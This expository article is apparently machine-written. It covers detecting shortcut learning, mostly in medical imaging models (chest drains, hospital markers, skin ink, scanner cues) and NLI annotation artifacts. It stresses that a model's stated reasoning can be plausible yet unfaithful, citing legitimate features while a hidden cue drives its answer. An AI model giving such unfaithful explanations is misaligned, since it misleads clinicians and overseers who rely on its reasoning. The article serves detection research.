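# Detecting shortcut learning when a model's stated reasoning cites only legitimate features

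## Shortcuts, legitimate features and stated reasoning

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns to reach the right answer through a cue that merely accompanied that answer in its training data. Such a model scores well on data that resemble its training set but can fail where the cue is absent. Many models now write out reasons for their answers. When those reasons cite only legitimate features, a reader cannot tell from the text that the model used a shortcut.

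Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and reports a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* places this emergency among the findings that should reach a clinician within minutes. The model's report cites the pleural line, the thin edge of a lung that has come away from the ribs, which is also what a radiologist looks for. But the model's answer depends on a chest drain, the tube a doctor has already inserted to let the air out. Removing the tube from the image makes the model stop reporting a pneumothorax, while removing only the pleural line leaves its answer unchanged.

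The report is accurate for this patient, whose lung has collapsed and whose scan shows the line where the report places it. The model fails on the next patient, who has the same line but no drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening while a treated one is usually benign, so a model that depends on drains misses the cases that matter most. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the same risk in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has placed a drain.

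### What counts as a shortcut

The label is the answer that comes with each training example, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". A *shortcut*, such as the drain, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task's designers want to measure, so it can fail on other data. A *legitimate feature*, such as the pleural line, is a property of the input that the task's experts accept as evidence for the answer.

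*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) puts this more formally. Some of the input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. Some spurious correlations exist in the world at large. For example, drains accompany pneumothorax because doctors treat pneumothorax with drains. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a hospital's marker predicts disease only because that hospital contributed most of the sick patients. Steinmann and colleagues use the term "shortcut" only when a model relies on the correlation. The wider definition counts the drain as a shortcut whether or not any model responds to it, which distinguishes the cue's presence from its use.

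Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" in quite different ways, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that they still lack a unified formal definition. The term is most often confused with noise, confounding and unfair bias.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to distinguish shortcuts from noise and overfitting. A model has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The presence of a white pixel is noise, since both kinds of picture have white pixels. A model that relies on quirks of individual training pictures is overfitting, and it does badly on new pictures from the same source. A model that relies on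 position or size does well on those new pictures, as does one that relies on shape, the intended rule. Distinguishing these three rules requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set, such as one with a star at the top left. A high score on ordinary test data therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

In the causal sense, a *confounder* is a common cause that makes two things correlate. Suppose a hospital puts its own metal marker on every film and also admits unusually sick patients. The hospital is the confounder, and the marker is the resulting shortcut. The drain shortcut needs no confounder, because the disease itself leads to the treatment. Medical-imaging authors often use "confounder" more loosely. For example, in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) apply "confounding feature" to any feature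 that a person would clearly rule out, which is close to what "shortcut" means. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning.

A model is unfairly biased when it works less well for some groups of patients than for others. A shortcut can cause this, but Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, stress that unequal performance can also arise without one. A disease may be harder to see in older patients, or their labels may be less reliable. A shortcut can also exist without unfair bias, since a model that depends on a marker in the corner of an image might fail equally for everyone once the marker changes.

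### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Stated reasoning* is any text in which a model explains its answer. It may be a chain of thought (the steps a model writes before answering), a rationale that follows the answer, or a justification inside a radiology report. In imaging, it comes mostly from *vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text. One prompt in *X-Ragent* (2026), a chest X-ray system, has the model describe the key findings first and then reason toward the answer. *CheXthought* (2026) is a dataset of clinical chains of thought for chest X-rays.

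An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a competent reader, whatever the model did, and *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and argued that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes it is the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case; the judge would have been more suspicious of an unconvincing one.

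The report on the collapsed lung is plausible but unfaithful, even though the line it cites is visible on the film. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that an objectively correct explanation may still be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. A radiologist who checks the report against the film will find the line and approve the report. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility, and if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

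In a second sense used in the literature, an output is "faithful" if it is true to the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against mixing this sense with the first. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) is largely concerned with this second sense when it reports that vision-language models often give plausible answers without grounding them in the image. A report that invents a pleural line is unfaithful in this sense, but the report in the example is not. Checking the text against the image therefore catches invented findings but does not reveal the model's reliance on the drain.

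Faithfulness also comes in degrees. If the model's answer depends mostly on the drain and only a little on the pleural line, a report that cites only the line is partly right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading explanations by degree of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes and none would meet a strict standard.

### Available, encoded, used, stated

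Whether a model "has" a shortcut is really four questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Question | What a yes means | The drain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it available? | The cue predicts the label in the data | Films with a drain carry the label "pneumothorax" more often than films without |
| Is it encoded? | The model's internal state reveals the cue | A second program, given only the model's internal numbers, can tell which films show a drain |
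| Is it used? | The cue changes the answer | The diagnosis changes when the drain disappears |
| Is it stated? | The stated reasoning cites the cue | The report gives the drain as a reason |

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a cue can be available in the data without the model encoding it. A small letter in the corner of a radiograph may predict the disease perfectly but never reach the model, because developers often shrink large radiographs before training and the letter becomes illegible.

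A model can encode an attribute without using it. A network that learns to describe X-rays in general will pick up information irrelevant to a given diagnosis, such as which hospital took the film, and its final step may ignore that information. Brown and colleagues make this point about age and sex, and Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, make it about scanners and hospitals. This limits what some tools can establish. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, look for shortcuts by testing whether I(E; A | Y) > 0, where E is the model's internal representation of an image, A is an attribute such as the patient's sex, and Y is the label. That is, they test whether the representation still carries information about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. A positive result shows that the model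 encodes the attribute, but not whether the diagnosis would change without it.

Determining whether a model uses a feature requires a *counterfactual*, the answer the model would have given if only that feature had been different. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, illustrate this with a model that scores résumés. An outside reader can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the score would change if the gender did. For the X-ray, the counterfactual is the model's answer on the same film without the drain. Real films do not come in such pairs, so testers usually have to make the second film themselves, and much of the difficulty of detection is in making it well.

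In the opening case, the drain is an *unstated influence*, a factor that changes the model's answers but that the model does not cite as a reason for them. A model can also mention a factor it does not use. Radiology reports routinely list tubes and lines, so a model may mention the drain even when its answer depends entirely on the lung. Whether the stated reasoning mentions a factor is therefore weak evidence of whether the model uses it. A cue that changes the answer must leave some trace inside the model, although a particular method of reading the internal state may miss it.

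### Average scores and the worst group

Studies of shortcuts rely on two measures, one of which is the *AUC* (area under the curve). It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives this equivalence. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

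An invented example shows how overall accuracy and AUC can hide a shortcut. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a pneumothorax, and 70 of those have a drain. Of the other 900, 45 have a drain for some other reason, such as fluid around the lung. A program that classifies each film only by whether it shows a drain gets 925 of the 1,000 right. It scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it with probability 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The two tie with probability 0.32, and a tie counts half, so the AUC is 0.825. Yet the program misses all 30 patients whose pneumothorax is untreated.

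*Worst-group accuracy* reveals this. It is the lowest accuracy among the four groups formed by dividing the patients by disease and by drain, and for this program it is zero. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues explain that the usual summaries look much better because large subgroups dominate an average and dangerous conditions tend to be rarer. The measure requires knowing which films contain the cue, so it cannot be computed for a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

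### Hard cases

The definition is harder to apply to portable scanners than to the drain. Hospitals use them for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the look of a portable film carries real information about how ill the patient is. Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia model could learn to raise its estimate for such films. They add that cues which reflect common medical practice "may even generalize well" while having little clinical use. Geirhos and colleagues recognise a shortcut by its failure on new kinds of data, but this cue may not fail, since a portable scanner may mean much the same thing in the next hospital. The cue is still a problem in a pneumonia model because the doctor who ordered the portable scan already knows that the patient is very ill and wants to know what is in the lungs. For a model that ranks patients by their risk of dying this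 week, the same cue would be fair evidence.

Age is harder still, because the same model can use it as both evidence and a shortcut. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model that takes age into account is relying on a real association. But if the older patients in the training set happened to come from a clinic that saw mostly severe cases, the model will also learn an association that doesn't hold elsewhere. Brown and colleagues treat the effect of such an attribute as the sum of a legitimate part and a shortcut part. They count it as a shortcut where it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and leave the user to decide what "considerably" means. This works if the test patients resemble those the model will serve. If the test data share the training set's sampling bias, a pure shortcut also improves performance, so this criterion can miss it. Removing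 the attribute's influence altogether is also risky, because, as Phuntsho and colleagues caution, forcing a model to ignore scanner or hospital can discard information about severity along with the artifact.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined why researchers call a correlation spurious. Few rely on a causal definition. Most object that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, will not hold on new data, would not be used by a human, or does harm. These criteria can conflict. For example, a chest drain is irrelevant to reading the lung, and relying on it is harmful in an emergency department, but its correlation with pneumothorax would hold in most hospital wards, and a radiologist who sees a drain does suspect a pneumothorax. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a judgement about a situation and rarely a property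 of the data.

Experts can usually say which features count as evidence once someone has stated what question the model should answer, for which patients and at what point in their care, so calling a feature a shortcut is not arbitrary. The label depends on that statement, and without it a detection test has no definite target. If a model uses the same films to check that a chest drain is in the right place, the drain is a legitimate feature.

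## Shortcuts found in medical images: hospital markers, scanners and treatment devices

Most of the well-documented shortcuts come from medical imaging, where hospitals leave traces on their images that often correlate with disease. The classic studies appeared between 2018 and 2023 and mostly concern convolutional networks that classify images. These networks output only a probability, with no stated reasoning to check, so researchers had to infer from the data and the errors what each network was using.

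### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the film

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained three versions of the same network to detect pneumonia, one on NIH radiographs, one on Mount Sinai radiographs and one on both. The version trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 at Indiana.

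The pooled AUC of 0.931 is strange even without the comparison with Indiana, because the same model had an AUC of only 0.733 on the NIH test films alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test films alone. Pooling raised the AUC because 34.2% of Mount Sinai films carried the label "pneumonia", against 1.2% of NIH films. A model that can tell which hospital a film came from can therefore predict the label fairly well from that alone.

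The published counts show how much. There were 14,515 positive films at Mount Sinai and 1,353 at NIH. Take a rule that calls every Mount Sinai film positive and every NIH film negative, without looking at the lungs. Its sensitivity (*se*), the share of positive films it catches, is 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915. Its specificity (*sp*), the share of negative films it clears, is 110,767 / 138,648 = 0.799. A random positive film outranks a random negative one with probability *se* × *sp*. The two tie when both come from the same hospital, and a tie counts half:

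AUC = *se* × *sp* + ½[*se*(1 − *sp*) + (1 − *se*)*sp*] = (*se* + *sp*)/2 = (0.915 + 0.799)/2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test films, which are a subset of the whole.

The same counts come close to explaining the full 0.931. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, and sorted the films within each hospital as well as the real model did, would score 0.929. In 73.1% of all pairs of a positive and a negative film, the positive one is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, and this model would get them all right. Another 18.4% of pairs lie within Mount Sinai, where it would be right 80.5% of the time, and 6.8% lie within NIH, where it would be right 73.3% of the time. It would get the remaining 1.7% wrong. The real model may not have worked this way, since most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients, whose lungs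 may have looked worse. But the pooled figure adds very little evidence that the model can find pneumonia beyond the two lower within-hospital figures.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital a film came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films (over 99.9% each), and for 95.6% of the Indiana films. Part of the evidence came from *hospital markers*, meaning tokens, laterality letters (the L or R that identifies the patient's side) or other text that reveals where or how a film was taken. The network responded strongly to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but other parts of the image were also sufficient. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences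 in image processing or compression could be responsible.

The problem remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. A network also correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test films came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after going through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's films had inverted colours, with air in white.

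To test whether a pneumonia model uses this information, Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each cohort overall. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below gives the AUC calculated for each cohort with the formula above, and the last two give the measured results.

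| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Model's AUC at the two hospitals | Model's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did equally well on internal and external tests. When prevalence was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, which Zech and colleagues call a tenfold difference, the internal AUC rose to 0.860 or 0.807, depending on which hospital had more cases. The result at Indiana did not improve, so the model had used the hospital to predict pneumonia. It is less certain that the model also became worse at Indiana, because only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. The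 same uncertainty applies to the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815. The model trained on both hospitals scored at least as well at Indiana as the models trained on one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Pooling the data had not clearly harmed the model, but it had made the internal test misleading.

Müller and Berens (2026) also found, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, that how much a model relied on a shortcut depended on how strongly the shortcut was correlated with the label in the training data. They found this across the datasets they used to benchmark methods for suppressing shortcuts. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in data where the diagnosis was correlated with the patient's sex.

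### COVID-19 and the limits of external validation

Early in the pandemic, several groups built COVID-19 detectors using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt detectors of this kind to see what the models had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and their negative X-rays came from the NIH collection.

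The detectors did very well on new films from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from one region and were published by one research team. These models also did well on new films from their own source and badly on films from elsewhere. The negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, over a different period, which apparently left enough differences for the models to exploit.

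Performance can drop on outside data for reasons other than shortcut learning, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler networks generalised no better, so excess capacity did not explain the drop. The two sets of labels also differed slightly in meaning. Films chosen for publication probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had clear lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

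Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a model's output and whose reliability is disputed, pointed to laterality markers. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' influence by swapping them between a positive film and a negative one. The negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and the positive film's fell by 5.63, dividing them by about 280. Because pasting anything into a radiograph might change a network's output, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a *control edit*, an edit of the same kind made where it should not matter. None of these swaps lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score more. In another film, moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to appear in positive films, also raised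 the score.

The markers differed between the American and Spanish collections, so models that relied on them performed worse on the other collection. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also use shortcuts present in both collections, recognising a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back. Patient positioning was also associated with COVID-19 in both. A model that relies on such a shared cue keeps its performance on the external test, so the test does not reveal the shortcut. Since half of the original performance had already been lost and shared cues could explain part of the rest, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected real signs of disease.

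External validation, which tests a model on data from institutions that did not supply its training data, mainly reveals shortcuts that differ between institutions. It can miss shortcuts such as chest drains, because a model that relies only on drains will have about the same AUC at any two hospitals with similar patients and treatment habits. A fall in performance is also ambiguous. Zech and colleagues note that disease severity, inclusion criteria and labelling can all move an external score in either direction.

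External validation is still worth doing, because it would have exposed the COVID-19 detectors at once. It used to be rare. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a systematic review in which only 6% of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI included any external validation.

### Chest drains and surgical ink

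Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drain shortcut by reviewing a model's errors. The model was a reproduction, released by Zech, of a network trained on the NIH films. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The model's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 did not show this difference, and 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

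This comparison is between different patients, so something other than the drain could explain the result. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small one is harder to see, so a model that looked only at the lung might also do worse on the undrained cases. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a classifier was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, both in patients with the condition and in patients without it. The size of the air pocket cannot explain the higher scores in patients who had no pneumothorax, so it is less likely to be the whole explanation.

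Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a skin cancer network, already approved as a medical device in Europe, on photographs of the same 130 moles with and without ink. Of these moles, 23 were melanomas. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

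The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike, so it barely changed their ranking, which is what determines the AUC. A researcher who looked only at the AUC might dismiss the change as small, even though false alarms would more than triple in a clinic that applies a fixed threshold.

Cropping the photographs to the mole itself raised specificity to 97.2%, higher than for the unmarked pictures, so cropping evidently did more than remove ink, perhaps by also removing other distracting skin. Comparing marked and unmarked pictures of the same mole is therefore the cleanest test of the ink's effect. The investigators suspect that melanomas in the training set had ink more often than harmless moles did, but they inferred this from the network's behaviour. Kelly and colleagues similarly describe an algorithm that was more likely to call a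 skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

### Hip fractures, scanner models and urgent orders

Some shortcuts are harder to see than a drain or a ring of ink. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict 20 facts from a hip radiograph: whether the hip was broken, five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's procedures. The networks could predict all 20 to some extent. They identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and could often tell whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79), about as well as they detected the fracture itself (0.78).

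Badgeley and colleagues then removed the shortcuts by changing which patients were in the test set. They matched the fractured hips with intact hips from patients with similar profiles, so that the profile no longer predicted fracture. They did not edit the images, so any real fracture was still visible. Matching on age and sex hardly changed the AUC (0.76). Matching on all the patient variables, including recent falls and pain, reduced it to 0.67. Also matching on the hospital variables, such as scanner and priority, reduced it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than guessing.

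The choice of scanner and the urgency of the order can predict a hip fracture, because hospitals send different patients to different machines and doctors order X-rays urgently when they suspect a fracture. A model given only the hospital variables and no image reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the model given only the image. A radiologist who already knows that the patient fell and that the order was urgent may count those facts twice by treating the network's output as independent evidence when it largely repeats them.

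Hip-fracture networks do not always learn these shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a network that Gale and colleagues had built from different data, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. The records for those patients contained fewer variables to match on, so the network could still have used an unrecorded shortcut, but it clearly did not depend on the recorded ones. The result also shows that matching does not by itself make fractures undetectable.

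### Contrast and sharpness

The contrast and sharpness of a medical image depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software, but signs of disease also appear in them. Developers can't crop these properties out as they can a marker. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a method to look for them before anyone trains a diagnostic model.

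Researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal chest films into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to distinguish the halves can only be responding to sharpness, because neither half contains disease. They trained a second network for contrast in the same way. They then tested both networks on a COVID-19 collection whose positive and negative films came from the same hospitals in the same months. Each network should be unable to separate the two groups in the original films, but should separate them almost perfectly after the researchers altered one group. Both networks passed, with AUCs close to 0.5 before the alteration and perfect separation after it.

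The sharpness detective separated COVID-19-positive from negative X-rays with an AUC of 0.84 on COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled from public sources. The contrast detective's AUC was 0.81. Neither had been trained to recognise COVID-19. On three collections that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two diagnostic models. The one trained on COVIDx had an internal AUC of 1.00 but scored only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three outside collections. The one trained on the clean collection had an internal AUC of 0.78 and scored 0.75 to 0.79 on the outside collections. Choosing between them by internal AUC would therefore have favored the model that performed worse on outside data. The experiment does not show how much of the failure came from contrast and sharpness, since COVIDx may contain other shortcuts. A detective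 shows that a cue is available, and a fuller audit would also measure how useful and how detectable the cue is.

### Foundation models and vision-language models

Few developers would now start from the networks used in these cases. Many start instead from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data that others adapt to their own tasks. Training on more varied images could in principle reduce the influence of any one hospital's practices, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it has not reduced it enough.

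The clearest results come from pathology, where laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models that turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers. For each of 2,000 image patches, covering five cancers and five medical centres, they found the 50 patches whose numbers were most similar. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours that share the patch's cancer type by the number that share its medical centre. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, so the centre shaped their representations more than the cancer did. The best model scored 1.2. For the most extreme model, a simple classifier could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

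The centre also affected the errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the patch. For the same extreme model, more than 95% of the closest ones did. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 pathology models, none of them fully robust. In that comparison, correcting both the stain colours and the models' internal representations did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also found no uniformly robust model, but models whose representations depended more on biology lost less performance to shortcuts.

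*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chest drains affect how well six CLIP-type models detect pneumothorax. These models learn from paired images and reports to score how well a phrase fits an image, and they don't generate text. In one test group, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, and in the other, none did. Five of the six models did better in the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but it detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another of the paper's tests, so this is weak evidence that it ignores the drains.

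A year later Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of one of the six models. The gap was small, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But in their drain group, both the positive and the negative films contained drains. A cue that every film shares cannot help to rank them, so even a model that relied heavily on drains might show little difference. The drain labels are also unreliable. An automatic detector had labelled the negative films, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" had one.

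Results are more mixed for models that answer in text. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open vision-language models yes-or-no questions about chest films. Of 432 films with a pneumothorax, Lingshu identified 67%, MedGemma 38%, and Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision none. Yet Qwen2.5-VL reported a drain in 52.7% of a sample of 150 of these films. If those reports are broadly right, it recognised a well-known shortcut for pneumothorax but still answered "no" every time, which is a different failure from relying on the shortcut.

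Recent papers still report the older cues. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) found that hospital tags on knee radiographs produced shortcuts in a network trained to grade arthritis, with low accuracy in the affected groups. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which catalogues shortcuts in medical questions that come with images, lists drains, portable-scanner markers and the visual style of a particular site. It also lists cues that matter more for question answering, such as an arrow pointing at the lesion or a manufacturer's name that reveals the treatment.

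### Why a sound explanation is always at hand

Some shortcuts would be obvious if the model had to explain its answer. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. An explanation based on the knee joint could not be convincing, because knees contain no sign of whether a person avoids beer or beans.

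In the clinical cases, the shortcut is correlated with real disease. Doctors insert a chest drain after finding air or fluid around a lung, ink surrounds a mole that someone thought worth removing, and an urgent hip X-ray often belongs to a patient who has fallen. The model's answer is therefore usually right, and the textbook reasons for it usually apply. When the network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined reported a pneumothorax on an X-ray with a drain, it was correct nine times in ten. If the network had also produced a written explanation citing the pleural line, that explanation would often have been true of the X-ray, whether the network had used the line or the drain.

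A careful reader could catch some exceptions. Kale and Bajwa point out that some NIH films carry the label "pneumothorax" although the drain has already removed the air and only the tube remains. A report that cites a pleural line on such a film is describing something that isn't there. But a vision-language model can easily write a convincing description. In the same study, MedGemma and Lingshu correctly described the edge of a collapsed lung on one film, while HuatuoGPT-Vision described the lungs on the same film as well expanded, with no air outside them and no shift of the structures between them. Both accounts used the vocabulary of a competent radiologist, and a reader without the film could not tell which one to believe.

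## Annotation artifacts in text and the partial-input test

In text datasets, shortcuts often come from the habits of the people who wrote the examples. An *annotation artifact* is a pattern left by the way a dataset was written or labelled that a model can use to predict the label. The best-studied artifacts are in datasets for *natural language inference* (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The legitimate feature is the relation between the two sentences, so a model should not be able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

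### How crowdworkers give the label away

The Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed online workers photo captions as premises and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The later MultiNLI dataset used the same method with premises from several genres. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the hypotheses, treating each as an unordered bag of words and two-word phrases. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples and for 53.9% and 52.3% of MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

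One SNLI premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses show how the label leaks:

| Hypothesis | Label | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Entailment | A vague number and no mention of gender |
| "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Neutral | A purpose that the caption doesn't mention |
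| "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Contradiction | A negation |

A reader who covers the premise can still guess all three labels. Workers who need a true sentence quickly tend to restate the premise in more general terms, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. For a neutral sentence, they add a plausible detail, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For a false one, they negate something or choose an incompatible activity, so "nobody" and "sleeping" suggest contradiction. "Cat" does too, probably because so many of the photographs described in the premises show dogs.

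Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The PMI between a word and a label is the logarithm of p(label given word) / p(label). Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, counted words in about a third of SNLI. In their sample, 84% of the hypotheses with the word "sleeping" were contradictions, against a third of all hypotheses. That ratio of about 2.5 gives a PMI of about 1.3 in base 2. But each of SNLI's five strongest contradiction words appears in at most 3.2% of its contradictions, so the classifier has to combine many such words. It can also use length, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words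 are neutral.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets on a couch. The first hypothesis contains generic words and the second a purpose clause, the same features that later revealed labels.

Artifacts don't make any single example wrong. The woman who sells sticks, for instance, does take money for them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people cannot find artifacts by inspecting examples one by one, because artifacts are visible only across the whole dataset.

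### Physicians and language models leave clues too

Examples written by experts can contain annotation artifacts, as those written by crowd workers do. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, Romanov and Shivade (2018) had four clinicians write MedNLI, a medical version of SNLI with 14,049 pairs whose premises come from the medical histories of intensive-care patients. A classifier that never saw the premise reached an F1 of 61.9, against 33.3 for guessing. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) got 62.6 with their own classifier. Their F1 is equivalent to accuracy here, so this means 890 of 1,422 test pairs were classified correctly.

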